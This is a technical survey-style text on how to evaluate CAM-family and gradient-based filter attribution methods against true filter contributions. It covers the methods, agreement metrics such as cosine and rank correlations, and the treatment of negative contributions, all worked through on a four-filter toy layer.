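αₖ × Σ Aₖ = Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) × ∂F/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Multiplying XGrad-CAM's coefficient for a filter by the filter's total activation gives exactly the sum of gradient times activation over its map. This holds in any differentiable network, for any map that is not entirely zero. It is derived here from the formula and is not a published finding. In the linear readout, XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM both give the coefficient wₖ/N.

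The summed gradient times activation also underlies the Taylor score, which Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, introduced as a cheap substitute for oracle pruning. Removing each of VGG-16's 4,224 convolutional feature maps in turn takes thousands of evaluations on the training set, and a first-order Taylor expansion replaces them with an estimate. It assumes that the loss, the training error that the network minimizes, changes in a straight line as the map's activations fall to zero, so the change is roughly the gradient times the activation. The score is

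| (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) × ∂C/∂Aₖ(i, j) |

where C is the loss. Training computes the same gradients already, so the score costs almost nothing extra.

The vertical bars denote the absolute value, which Molchanov and colleagues use for a reason specific to pruning. They average the score over many examples, and in a well-trained network the gradients of the loss tend to average to zero, so the signed products would nearly cancel. Taking absolute values prevents this, and pruning with them gave better accuracy.

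To explain a single prediction, one can replace the loss with the logit and drop the absolute value and the division by N. The filters in the toy layer then get scores of (3, 1, −4, 2), which are their true contributions. With the absolute value, filter 3 would get the highest score, and nothing would show that its contribution to the class is negative.

In a nonlinear network, the straight-line assumption can fail. For the output min(a₁, a₂) with activations of 1 and 3, the gradient is 1 for the first filter and 0 for the second. Gradient times activation therefore gives scores of 1 and 0, although removing either filter would lower the output by 1.

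### Scores from repeated runs

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, did without gradients. Their method removes each feature map in turn and uses the relative drop in the logit as the coefficient:

αₖ = [ F(all maps) − F(all maps, with map k at zero) ] / F(all maps)

The numerator is the ablation contribution, and the denominator is the same for all filters. For the toy layer, dividing the contributions by the logit of 2 gives (1.5, 0.5, −2, 1). These numbers have the right signs, ranking and proportions.

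The division reverses the sign of every coefficient if the logit is negative. Suppose that filter 3 had an activation of 8 instead of 4. It would contribute −8, and the logit would be −2. Ablation-CAM would then give filter 1, which still contributes 3, a coefficient of −1.5, and filter 3 a coefficient of +4. A logit close to zero would also make all the coefficients very large. The logit of the predicted class is usually well above zero, but those of other classes are more likely to be negative or close to zero. A test can avoid both problems by multiplying the coefficients by the logit before any comparison.

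Score-CAM also needs one run per filter, but it alters the image instead of the layer. As *Score-CAM* (2019) proposes, it enlarges a feature map to the size of the image, rescales the values to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the image by this mask. Where the filter was inactive, the image goes dark. The coefficient is the class probability for the masked image minus the probability for a baseline image:

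αₖ = p(image × maskₖ) − p(baseline image)

*Poly-CAM* (2022) describes a second version, which hides the region instead of revealing it and measures how far the probability falls, and a third, which combines the two.

All of these scores measure the importance of the region where a filter is active, not the filter's contribution. Filters 3 and 4 of the toy layer have the same averaged activation. If their activation maps are also the same, their masks are identical and Score-CAM gives them the same coefficient, even though filter 3 contributes −4 and filter 4 contributes +2. A filter's class weight doesn't directly affect its coefficient, because the network processes the masked image with all of its filters in place. Score-CAM's coefficients are therefore not estimates of wₖaₖ, though the method may still find the right part of the image.

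Score-CAM also requires the most computation of these methods. Ablation-CAM can store the feature maps and rerun only the later layers, but Score-CAM has to run the whole network once for each map, which takes 512 forward passes for the final maps of VGG16.

### Scores from dividing up the output

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, resembles a backward pass but uses a different slope at each nonlinear unit. The gradient is the slope at the unit's actual input. DeepLIFT uses the average slope between the baseline input and the actual input:

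[ f(z) − f(z₀) ] / (z − z₀)

Here f is the unit's function, z its actual input and z₀ its input at the baseline. In the earlier example, the output is ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) and both activations are 1. The unit's input rises from −1 at the baseline to 1, and its output rises from 0 to 1. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and each filter gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The gradient is 1, so gradient times activation would give each filter 1, for a total of 2 when the output is only 1.

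Jung and Oh apply DeepLIFT with a zero baseline to the feature maps and add up the scores over each map:

αₖ = Σᵢⱼ (DeepLIFT score of Aₖ(i, j))

Jung and Oh's method, LIFT-CAM, takes one backward pass, plus a run of the later layers at the baseline to find each z₀. Its coefficients satisfy completeness and are intended as a fast approximation of Shapley values. Jung and Oh prove that the two are equal when the later layers are linear. For the toy layer, LIFT-CAM returns exactly (3, 1, −4, 2).

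The approximation gets worse as nonlinear layers accumulate, but few nonlinear layers follow the last convolutional layer. Ancona and colleagues found a more serious failure in networks that multiply features together, such as gated recurrent networks. In these networks, DeepLIFT's scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the logit and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each unit's share among its own inputs, and so on. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, each input receives a share in proportion to what it added to the unit's total:

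relevance of input i = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × relevance of unit j

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of input i times its weight into unit j, and zⱼ is the unit's total input, including the bias. A tiny number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero and gives this version its name, ε-LRP. In the toy layer, the starting relevance is the logit, 2. Filter 1 contributed 3 to this total, so it receives (3/2) × 2 = 3. Filter 3 contributed −4, so it receives (−4/2) × 2 = −4. The relevance of a feature map is the sum of the relevance at all its positions.

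Ancona and colleagues prove that, apart from ε, this version of LRP is the same as gradient times activation when ReLU is the only nonlinear function. This is because ReLU's output divided by its input equals its gradient, which is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. The scores therefore fail in the same way. For ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), each filter gets 1, and the bias gets the remaining −1. LRP has other rules, some of which discard negative relevance and produce different scores.

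*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) extends LRP to show what an individual filter detects. Ordinary LRP already produces a relevance value for every channel on its way back to the pixels. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) blocks all but one channel in a layer and continues the backward pass, which produces a heatmap for that channel alone. To show what the channel encodes, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which it was most relevant to a prediction, rather than those in which it was most active, because a strongly active channel may be of little use to the model.

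In one of their examples, a network recognizes a woodpecker, the northern flicker. The ordinary heatmap highlights the head, especially the black eye and the red stripe, but according to the channel scores, the most relevant pattern is the dotted texture on the bird's body. The names "dots" and "red spot" are the researchers' interpretations of the example images. Each channel's score is still its LRP relevance, so a test of CRP's filter scores is a test of LRP.

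### Results and costs compared

The table lists what each method returns for the toy layer. If a method has more than one form, the table uses the logit form. "Later layers" means everything between the scored maps and the logit.

| Method | Toy layer | What the score measures | Cost beyond the first forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.3, 2, −1, 0.5 | effect per unit of activation | none |
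| Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM | the same, divided by N | effect per unit of activation | one backward pass through the later layers |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.06, 0.67, 0, 0.125, times e² | positive effect per unit, adjusted for the filter's contribution | one backward pass through the later layers |
| Score-CAM | depends on the image | effect of showing a region | one full forward pass per filter, plus one for the baseline image |
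| Ablation-CAM | 1.5, 0.5, −2, 1 | contribution, divided by the logit | one run of the later layers per filter |
| LIFT-CAM | 3, 1, −4, 2 | contribution | one run of the later layers at the baseline, one backward pass through them |
| Taylor score (signed, summed) | 3, 1, −4, 2 | contribution | one backward pass through the later layers |
| ε-LRP | 3, 1, −4, 2 | contribution | one backward pass through the later layers |
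| CRP | 3, 1, −4, 2 | contribution | as for LRP, plus one backward pass to the pixels for each channel's heatmap |

Comparing raw Grad-CAM coefficients with contributions will make the method look bad even where its gradients are correct. In the toy layer, the raw coefficients rank filter 2 first instead of filter 1. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how people use the coefficients. Selvaraju and colleagues write that αₖ captures the "importance" of a feature map for a class, and a user who lists the most important filters for one image will probably take the highest coefficients. Testing the raw values shows how wrong that list would be, while testing the coefficients multiplied by total activation shows whether the gradients contain the right information. An evaluation should state which test it uses.

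### From filter scores to a heatmap

The CAM methods share their last steps. They multiply each feature map by its coefficient, add up the results position by position and apply ReLU:

heatmap(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j) )

They then enlarge this small grid to the size of the image and usually rescale its values to between 0 and 1.

Multiplying by Aₖ makes sense when the coefficient is per unit of activation. CAM's coefficients are the bare weights, and with them the toy layer's weighted sum averages 2 over the map before ReLU, which equals the logit. LIFT-CAM's coefficients are the correct contributions, which already include the activation, so the multiplication counts it twice and the average becomes 3 × 10 + 1 × 0.5 − 4 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 22.5. Good filter scores are therefore weak evidence of a good heatmap, and vice versa.

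The sum over filters also loses most of the information about individual scores. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 filters with maps of 14×14 positions, so 512 coefficients are reduced to a heatmap of 196 values, and infinitely many sets of coefficients produce the same heatmap. For instance, if filters 3 and 4 have identical maps and their correct coefficients are −1 and 0.5, swapping the coefficients credits the wrong filter but leaves the heatmap unchanged.

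ReLU then sets every negative sum to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include it to show only what supports the class, and they expect negative positions to belong to other objects. As Kim and colleagues point out, the min-max rescaling that follows assigns zero to the position with the lowest value, even if that position affected the output, and the finished map does not add up to the class probability.

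Enlarging a 14×14 grid to cover a 224×224 image adds no detail, since each value covers a block of 16×16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that this coarseness is why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles in a segmentation task.

A test of filter scores therefore has to use the coefficients before any of these steps. A finished heatmap can locate objects well even when the signs of the filter weights have been lost. Selvaraju and colleagues measured how often a box drawn around the bright region failed to locate the labelled object. Removing ReLU raised Grad-CAM's error from 59.65 to 74.98 percent, so ReLU helps to locate objects. But replacing every gradient with its absolute value lowered the error to 58.19 percent, even though that change would turn filter 3's weight of −1 into +1 and make a filter that counts against the class appear to support it. Selvaraju and colleagues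 kept the signs, partly because the altered maps looked slightly worse. They also noted that most of the test images contain only one class, which makes the test a poor check on whether a map distinguishes between classes.

The other results come from *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and Mcmillan, 2025), which compared heatmaps by insertion. This test adds pixels to a reference image, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and measures the average class probability along the way. On photographs of birds with a 50-layer residual network, Grad-CAM scored 0.612, Score-CAM 0.611, and Grad-CAM++ and LIFT-CAM 0.610 each, with margins of about 0.045. The scores were too close to distinguish Grad-CAM from LIFT-CAM, even though a network of this kind normally ends in a linear readout, where Grad-CAM's coefficients are proportional to the weights and LIFT-CAM's are the exact contributions.

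## How should agreement with the true contributions be measured?

An agreement metric measures, as a single number, how well the scores s₁ to sₙ that a method gives the n filters of a layer match their true contributions c₁ to cₙ. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, allows "any suitable similarity metric" in its online review of ground-truth tests. The choice of metric matters because each one ignores something different. For the toy layer, the agreement between the class weights and the contributions is 0.62 on one metric and 0 on another.

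### What each metric ignores

Cosine similarity treats the two lists as arrows and measures the angle between them:

cosine = Σₖ sₖcₖ / ( √Σₖ sₖ² × √Σₖ cₖ² )

It runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves it unchanged, so it ignores overall scale.

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of the two lists after each has had its own mean subtracted:

Pearson = Σₖ (sₖ − s̄)(cₖ − c̄) / ( √Σₖ (sₖ − s̄)² × √Σₖ (cₖ − c̄)² )

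Here s̄ and c̄ are the means. Pearson correlation ignores shift as well as scale, so adding 5 to every score makes no difference.

Spearman correlation replaces the values with their ranks and then computes the Pearson correlation. If no values are tied, this simplifies to

Spearman = 1 − 6 Σₖ dₖ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where dₖ is the difference between filter k's two ranks. Kendall correlation also uses only the order, but it counts pairs of filters:

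Kendall = (C − D) / ( n(n − 1)/2 )

C is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A Kendall value of 0 means that half the pairs are in the right order, and 0.5 means that three quarters are. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prefers Kendall for individual explanations because it is more sensitive to local swaps. The formulas confirm that swapping two neighbours in a ranking of n filters lowers Kendall (n + 1)/3 times as much as Spearman. In a layer of 2,048 filters, that is 683 times as much, but the swap still lowers Kendall by only about a millionth.

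Top-k overlap is the number of filters that appear among the k highest in both lists, divided by k. It ignores every filter outside the two top-k groups and the order within them. *MCIR* (2026) instead uses the Jaccard index, which divides the same count by the number of filters that appear in either group. If two top-10 lists share five filters, the overlap is 0.5 but the Jaccard index is 5/15, or 0.33, so results on the two scales are not comparable.

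Error metrics ignore nothing. The root mean squared error (RMSE) and the mean absolute error are

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σₖ (sₖ − cₖ)² )

MAE = (1/n) Σₖ |sₖ − cₖ|

Both error measures are zero when the scores match the contributions perfectly. They make sense only if the scores and the contributions are in the same units, here the logit's units. Raw Grad-CAM coefficients are effects per unit of activation, so they don't meet this condition. Scaling both lists to length 1 removes the problem, but the squared distance between them is then 2 − 2 × cosine, so this kind of normalized error gives the same information as cosine similarity.

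### The toy layer under six metrics

The true contributions are (3, 1, −4, 2). The table shows how well three explanations agree with them: the class weights, the averaged activations, and the coefficients of Ablation-CAM, which are the true contributions divided by the logit. The ranks are based on the signed values.

| Scores | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Top-1 overlap | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
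| Weights: 0.3, 2, −1, 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 2.21 |
| Activations: 10, 0.5, 4, 4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 1 | 5.41 |
| Ablation-CAM: 1.5, 0.5, −2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.37 |

For the weights, the products in the numerator of the cosine are 0.9, 2, 4 and 1, which sum to 7.9. The lengths of the two lists are 5.48 and 2.31, so the cosine is 7.9/12.66 = 0.62. Just over half of the numerator comes from filter 3, whose value is strongly negative in both lists.

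Filter 3 has no such advantage in the rank metrics. The true order is 1, 4, 2, 3, and the order by weight is 2, 4, 1, 3. Filters 1 and 2 are each two places off, so Spearman is 1 − (6 × 8)/(4 × 15) = 0.20. Of the six pairs, the three that include filter 3 are in the right order and the other three are not, so Kendall is 0.

Without filter 3, cosine falls only to 0.50, but Pearson drops to −0.91, and Spearman and Kendall both drop to −1. The weights rank the filters that support the class in exactly the reverse order of their true contributions.

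The activations do worse than the weights on cosine, Pearson and RMSE but better on every measure that depends on order, even though they give filter 3 a positive score. A paper that reported only Spearman would recommend the activations, and one that reported only cosine would recommend the weights. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data with known attributions, found a similar but smaller disagreement between measures. Its own method had the highest Spearman correlation on every dataset, but the older methods LIME and SHAP each beat it on top-k precision (the same thing as top-k overlap) on one dataset, SHAP by only 0.001.

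In large networks, predictions can also match the size of effects better than their order. *DifFRACT* (2026) predicted how strongly features inside an image-generating model influence each other and compared the predictions with measured effects. For features in the part of the model that processes text, the median Pearson correlation was 0.76, but the median Spearman correlation was only 0.56. The predictions matched the strong influences well, which was enough for a high Pearson correlation. The order among pairs with similar, weaker predictions was mostly noise, which lowered the Spearman correlation because it counts those pairs too.

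### Matching the metric to the use

Someone who wants to know how much each filter added to the logit needs an error metric such as RMSE. The weights have an RMSE of 2.21, not much better than the 2.74 that a list of zeros would get. Checking completeness is not enough, because it tests only the sum of the scores. The weights add up to 1.8, close to the logit of 2, but they differ from the filters' true contributions by 2.7, 1, 3 and 1.5. If only the proportions matter, cosine similarity is enough, and Ablation-CAM correctly gets a perfect score.

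Spearman or Kendall correlation is the natural choice when the ranking of all the filters matters, for example when deciding in what order to inspect them. Kendall is easier to interpret because it translates directly into the share of filter pairs in the right order.

Many users look only at the first few filters, and top-k overlap suits them best. The result depends heavily on k. For the weights of the toy layer, the overlap is 0 at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 2 and 1 at k = 3, and it is always 1 when k includes every filter. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) found that two approximate methods agreed strongly on the highest-ranked items but often diverged further down. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, set k to the number of variables whose true importance is above zero. In the toy layer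 k would be 3, so the weights would score 1 for finding the filters that support the class, whatever their order. Reporting the overlap at several values of k avoids relying on a single choice.

Top-k overlap also treats a near miss like a bad one. A method that put filter 4 first instead of filter 1 would score 0 at k = 1, the same as the weights, which put filter 2 first, although filter 4 contributes twice as much as filter 2. An error metric, in contrast, can miss changes at the top of the list. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran the same explanation method on the same model and input and found that the distance between the resulting lists could be small even when the top features changed. In their opening example, two runs explaining why a model refused a loan share none of their top three reasons.

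*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) combines order and size in one score, ARCC, which is the harmonic mean of three numbers. One comes from removing pixels in order of importance and depends only on their ranking. The other two measure how stable a heatmap is and how little of the image it covers, and both depend on the actual values. ARCC scores heatmaps without any ground truth, so it does not measure agreement with filter contributions. A similar score for filters could take the harmonic mean of cosine and Spearman, but this makes no sense when either is negative, and readers cannot tell from it which of the two is low. For the weights it would be 0.30, which would not show that their proportions are fairly good but their order is poor.

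Rank-biased overlap, which Hwang and colleagues use, averages the overlap between the top k filters in two rankings over all k, with more weight on small k. It ignores the sizes of the contributions, and its scores need careful interpretation. Under Hwang and colleagues' settings, a completely reversed ranking of four filters still scores 0.52, because the two lists always agree once they include every filter.

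*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measures order and size separately. It uses Spearman correlation for the ranking, then checks whether the scores of the top two features have the same ratio as the output changes those features cause. Filters 2 and 3 have the largest absolute weights, in a ratio of 2 to 1, but removing them changes the logit by 1 and 4, respectively. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also report selection, order and relative size as three separate results. This seems the better practice for filter scores, because the three results measure different things and readers can see which one a method fails on.

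### Should contributions be compared by Pearson or cosine?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, recommend Pearson correlation over cosine similarity for evaluating short text descriptions of what a neuron or filter detects, such as "pets". They compare one neuron's activations across many images with whether each image contains the concept. A test of contributions instead compares many filters on one image.

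They first damaged correct descriptions, either by deleting half of a concept's labels or by adding enough wrong labels to double the total. A usable metric's score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 metrics passed, including Pearson and cosine. They then took neurons whose correct concept they knew and measured how reliably each metric scored the right descriptions above the wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pearson averaged 0.88, cosine 0.87 and Spearman 0.09.

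Cosine did well on the second test until 1 was added to every activation of the concept neurons in a network trained on bird photographs. Its scores on this test measure how well it picks out correct descriptions, not cosine similarity. The paper's text reports a fall from 99.07 to 0.93 percent, while the table beside it gives 0.8985 and 0.0443. The table is probably the safer source, because its stated difference of 0.8542 matches its two values, but the drop is large in both. Every other metric stayed exactly the same, including Pearson at 0.8883.

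To see the cause, suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on the first of ten images and 0 on the rest. The correct concept is present only in the first image, and a much more general one is present in the first nine. The cosine similarity with the activations is 1 for the correct concept and 0.33 for the general one. After adding 1 to every activation, it is 0.55 for the correct concept and 0.92 for the general one. The Pearson correlation is 1 for the correct concept and 0.11 for the general one, both before and after the change.

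Oikarinen and colleagues consider cosine's sensitivity to the mean a flaw because a neuron's average activation has no functional importance, since the biases of the next layer could absorb it. That is a good reason to compare activations by Pearson, but it does not apply to contributions. Adding 5 to each contribution in the toy layer changes (3, 1, −4, 2) to (8, 6, 1, 7). Pearson, Spearman and Kendall all remain at 1, even though filter 3 now appears to raise the logit by 1 when it lowers it by 4, and the total is 22 instead of 2. Cosine drops to 0.60. The mean that Pearson subtracts from the contributions is also meaningful, because in a linear readout it equals the logit minus the bias, divided by the number of filters.

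The argument about biases does reveal a weakness in contributions measured from zero. If filter 3's activation and the bias were both 1 higher in every image, the network would produce the same logits, but the filter's contribution would be −5 instead of −4. Measuring each filter from its own average over the dataset solves this because the added constant cancels. Pearson correlation doesn't remove the constant, since it subtracts an average over the filters in one image.

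Once a test has fixed a baseline, cosine similarity is better than Pearson correlation for signed contributions. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, used average cosine similarity over many examples to compare explanations with a known ground truth, and Domeniconi and colleagues did the same for heatmaps of synthetic images. Pearson makes sense when a method's scores have no meaningful zero. For example, rescaling the toy contributions to between 0 and 1 gives (0.875, 0.625, 0, 0.75), which has a Pearson correlation of 1 with the original contributions but a cosine similarity of only 0.66. Pearson is fairer in that case, but the test cannot check signs.

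The two metrics are nearly equal when positive and negative values roughly cancel, as the toy layer's weights do. They differ when most values have the same sign. Cosine similarity can then be high even for unrelated lists, so it needs to be compared with the level expected by chance.

### Images, layers and large filters

A test usually covers many images. It can average the metric over images, as *AGOP-IxG* does with Spearman, or compute it once on the pooled values from all images. Suppose the toy filters contribute (12, 8, 0, 0) in a second image, for a logit of 20. Ablation-CAM divides by the logit and returns (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). Its cosine is 1 on both this image and the original, but pooling the eight values gives 0.58 because Ablation-CAM divides by a different logit for each image. The average is the right summary for judging explanations of single predictions. Pooling is appropriate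 only if users will compare scores between images.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) used Grad-CAM maps and ranked regions within each image before combining the images. This keeps a few images with unusually large values from determining the result.

Pooling across layers can be even more misleading. Suppose that two filters in an early layer contribute 1 and 2, and two in a late layer contribute 11 and 12. A method that returns 2 and 1 for the first pair and 12 and 11 for the second has the order backwards in both layers. Yet over all four filters, the method has a Pearson correlation of 0.98 and a Spearman correlation of 0.60, because it correctly gives the late layer larger values. Grad-CAM's factor of 1/N adds another distortion, since N is four times as large for 14×14 maps as for 7×7 maps. Scoring each layer separately is safer.

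Even within one layer, a single large filter can dominate the cosine similarity, because cosine weights filters by the squares of their contributions. Suppose one filter contributes 100 and 2,047 others contribute 1 each. A method that scores the first filter correctly and gives the others zero has a cosine of 0.91, although it misses 95 percent of the total contribution, because the small filters make up only 17 percent of the sum of squares. The mean absolute error weights filters in proportion to their size. Repeating the comparison without the largest few filters shows how much of the agreement depends on them.

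### Ties among inactive filters

A filter whose activation is zero everywhere in an image contributes exactly zero to a linear readout. Many filters may be inactive on the same image, so rank metrics need a rule for ties. The usual rule gives tied filters the average of the ranks they occupy. Kendall's tau also has a version that corrects for ties, tau-b, which *MCIR* uses.

These corrections do not help if only one of the lists has ties. Suppose 90 percent of the filters contribute zero, and a method orders all the active filters correctly but gives the inactive ones tiny random scores around zero. Spearman is then about √(1 − 0.9³) = 0.52 and tau-b about √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44, while cosine stays close to 1. Spearman and tau-b are low because the method orders filters that have no true order. Oikarinen and colleagues give a similar explanation for Spearman's poor results in their tests, where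 most images neither activated the neuron nor contained the concept.

One remedy is to treat nearly equal scores as equal. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* sorts the scores from high to low and starts a new group only when a score falls more than a set tolerance below the highest in the current group. The scores in a group all get the average of their ranks. The tolerance then also needs to be reported. Breaking ties by filter number is a mistake, because both lists then put their inactive filters in the same arbitrary order, which the metric counts as agreement.

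### How certain is an agreement score?

A confidence interval should treat the image as the unit, because filters scored on the same image are not independent observations. The simplest method is the bootstrap, which draws the same number of images at random with replacement, recomputes the average, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results. If cosine similarity averages 0.80 over 100 images with a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval is roughly 0.76 to 0.84. To compare two explanation methods, one should bootstrap the difference between their scores on the same images, since some images are harder for both. These intervals apply only to the network tested, so extending the claim to other networks requires testing several of them.

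Random sampling in the explanations or in the ground truth adds a second source of error. Hwang and colleagues compare all ten pairs of five runs and note that the pairs are not independent because they share runs. Treating them as ten independent observations would make the interval too narrow.

Sampled ground truth, such as a Shapley value averaged over 100 random orders, also limits the agreement a method can reach. If two independent estimates of the true values have a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with each other, even a flawless method should correlate with either one at only about 0.90, the square root of 0.81. For rankings, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) treats each score as a distribution instead of a single number and looks for the longest run of top-ranked features whose order is reliable. The same check on a sampled ground truth would show how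 large k can be before top-k overlap starts to measure noise.

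## How should negative contributions be treated?

A test can treat negative contributions, like filter 3's −4 in the toy layer, in three ways: keep their signs, drop the signs or set the values to zero. This choice can make the same explanation look perfect or worthless. The sign of a contribution depends on the baseline and on which output the contribution refers to, so both must be defined before any comparison.

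### Negative for which output?

Suppose a filter adds 3 to the logit of "wolf" and 5 to the logit of "dog", the only rival class. With the filter, the logits are 2 and 0, and the probability of "wolf" is 0.88. Without it, the logits would be −1 and −5, and the probability would be 0.98. The filter therefore makes "wolf" less likely, even though its contribution to the wolf logit is positive. Its contribution to the difference between the two logits is 3 − 5 = −2.

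Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call a feature of this kind a weak positive contributor and prove when it occurs. Let ξ be the amount that the filter adds to the target's logit and ξⱼ the amount it adds to the logit of rival j. A filter with a positive ξ lowers the target's probability if

e^ξ < Σⱼ qⱼ e^ξⱼ

Here qⱼ is rival j's share of the probability outside the target class when the filter is absent. Suppose the filter adds 3 to the logit of the target class, "wolf", 5 to that of "dog" and nothing to any other. Since e³ is about 20 and e⁵ about 148, the filter lowers the wolf probability if the share for "dog" is above about 13 percent. Just above that threshold, the filter adds only about 0.65 to the rivals' logits on average. Comparing 3 with this average would wrongly suggest that the filter raises the wolf probability,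 because the average understates the effect of the rival that gains most.

The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses photographs to show that explaining a class's raw score and explaining its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), produce different heatmaps for the same prediction. The heatmaps differ because evidence for "locomotive" lowers the probability of "passenger car", while the raw score for "passenger car" can respond positively to several classes.

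With a single rival, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits. In a linear readout, filter k contributes (wₖ − vₖ)aₖ to that difference, where vₖ is the rival's weight, so the ground truth remains exact. With several rivals, the log-odds are no longer a sum over filters, but their gradient is still informative. The gradient of log p with respect to aₖ is the target's weight minus the probability-weighted average of all classes' weights, so it is zero for a filter with the same weight for every class. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) supports starting the backward pass at the softmax output for this reason, and applies this to XGrad-CAM and other methods. According to the review, some methods need their ReLU removed first, presumably because ReLU would erase the evidence for rival classes.

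An explanation method and its ground truth must therefore refer to the same output. If the method explains the probability and the ground truth describes the logit, the filter in the wolf example gets a negative score and a true contribution of +3, and both are correct. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explicitly requires every method in a comparison to explain the same function.

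### Signed, absolute and rectified comparison

The explanation (3, 1, 4, 2) for the toy layer, whose true contributions are (3, 1, −4, 2), is wrong only in the sign of filter 3. If the signs are kept, the products of scores and contributions are 9, 1, −16 and 4, which sum to −2. Both lists have a squared length of 30, so the cosine similarity is −2/30 = −0.07. If the signs are ignored, the lists are identical and the cosine is 1. Rectifying both lists, which means setting their negative values to zero, changes the contributions to (3, 1, 0, 2) and leaves the explanation unchanged, so the cosine is 14/(√14 × √30) = 0.68.

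| Explanation | Mistake | Signed | Absolute | Rectified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | filter 3 has the wrong sign | −0.07 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 3, 1, 0, 2 | filter 3 is missing | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 3, 1, −1, 2 | filter 3 is too weak | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| −3, −1, 4, −2 | every sign is wrong | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

An absolute comparison gives a perfect score to an explanation with every sign reversed. A rectified comparison lowers the score when a method turns negative evidence into support, but not when the method omits negative evidence or gets its size wrong. Only the signed comparison lowers the score for all four errors.

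The signed cosine does not penalize all sign errors equally, however. If an otherwise perfect explanation gets the sign of filter k wrong, its cosine drops from 1 to 1 − 2cₖ²/Σc². This is −0.07 for filter 3 but 0.93 for filter 2, which contributes only 1. An explanation can therefore have a high signed cosine despite many sign errors among filters with small contributions. In a linear readout with a zero baseline, the sign of a filter's contribution is just the sign of its class weight, so sign errors there are hard to excuse.

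### When is it reasonable to drop the signs?

The signed comparison should be the default for explaining a single prediction. Anyone who reads the scores (3, 1, 4, 2) will conclude that the dog collar was the strongest evidence for "wolf", when it was the strongest evidence against it.

The absolute comparison suits a different purpose, finding the filters that affect the output in either direction. In *REACH*, Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026) use absolute scores to find which filters are needed in a convolutional network that estimates how radio signals change on their way to and from moving vehicles. They multiply the absolute activation by the absolute gradient and average the result, because non-negative scores are convenient for ranking filters and setting thresholds. Of 1,280 filters, 232 had consistently low scores in all six radio environments. A strongly negative filter would be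 a bad candidate for removal, so ignoring signs makes sense here. But they trained their smaller networks from scratch, so the good accuracy of those networks shows that the original could be narrower and is not evidence that the scores picked out the right filters.

In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) started ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores after an experiment on handwritten digits. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels, blackened the rest and measured the network's accuracy. Accuracy fell when they kept between about 20 and 80 percent of the pixels, which suggested to them that pixels with negative scores mattered too. When they ranked by absolute value instead, accuracy was above 98 percent for every digit with only 5 percent of the pixels. But the signed ranking did better at even smaller percentages.

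Cai and colleagues found the same problem in ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". This test removes the pixels with the highest scores from every image, trains the network again and treats a large loss of accuracy as a sign of a good explanation. Pixels with negative scores remain, and they can contain a lot of information. In an image of a "7", for example, they can trace a "1". After Cai and colleagues removed the top 90 percent of pixels according to integrated gradients, a retrained digit classifier still reached 97.0 percent accuracy, compared with 78.6 percent after random removal. By ROAR's standard, integrated gradients was much worse than chance. Yet when they kept only the top 10 percent, accuracy was 99.0 percent, so the pixels with the highest scores were useful. In one of their test cases, removing pixels by absolute score brought accuracy 6 percent below random removal, as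 one would expect from a good explanation.

A retrained network is the wrong reference for an explanation, but one lesson from retraining also applies to filters. A feature with a large negative score is influential, yet ranking scores from highest to lowest places it below features that do nothing. Cai and colleagues also criticize an earlier comparison that mixed signed scores with methods that return only magnitudes. Different pixels are removed under the two kinds of ranking, so the results may differ for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanations. A test of filter scores has to convert both of the lists it compares in the same way. A method that returns only magnitudes can be fairly judged on magnitudes, but the result doesn't show whether the method can distinguish support from opposition.

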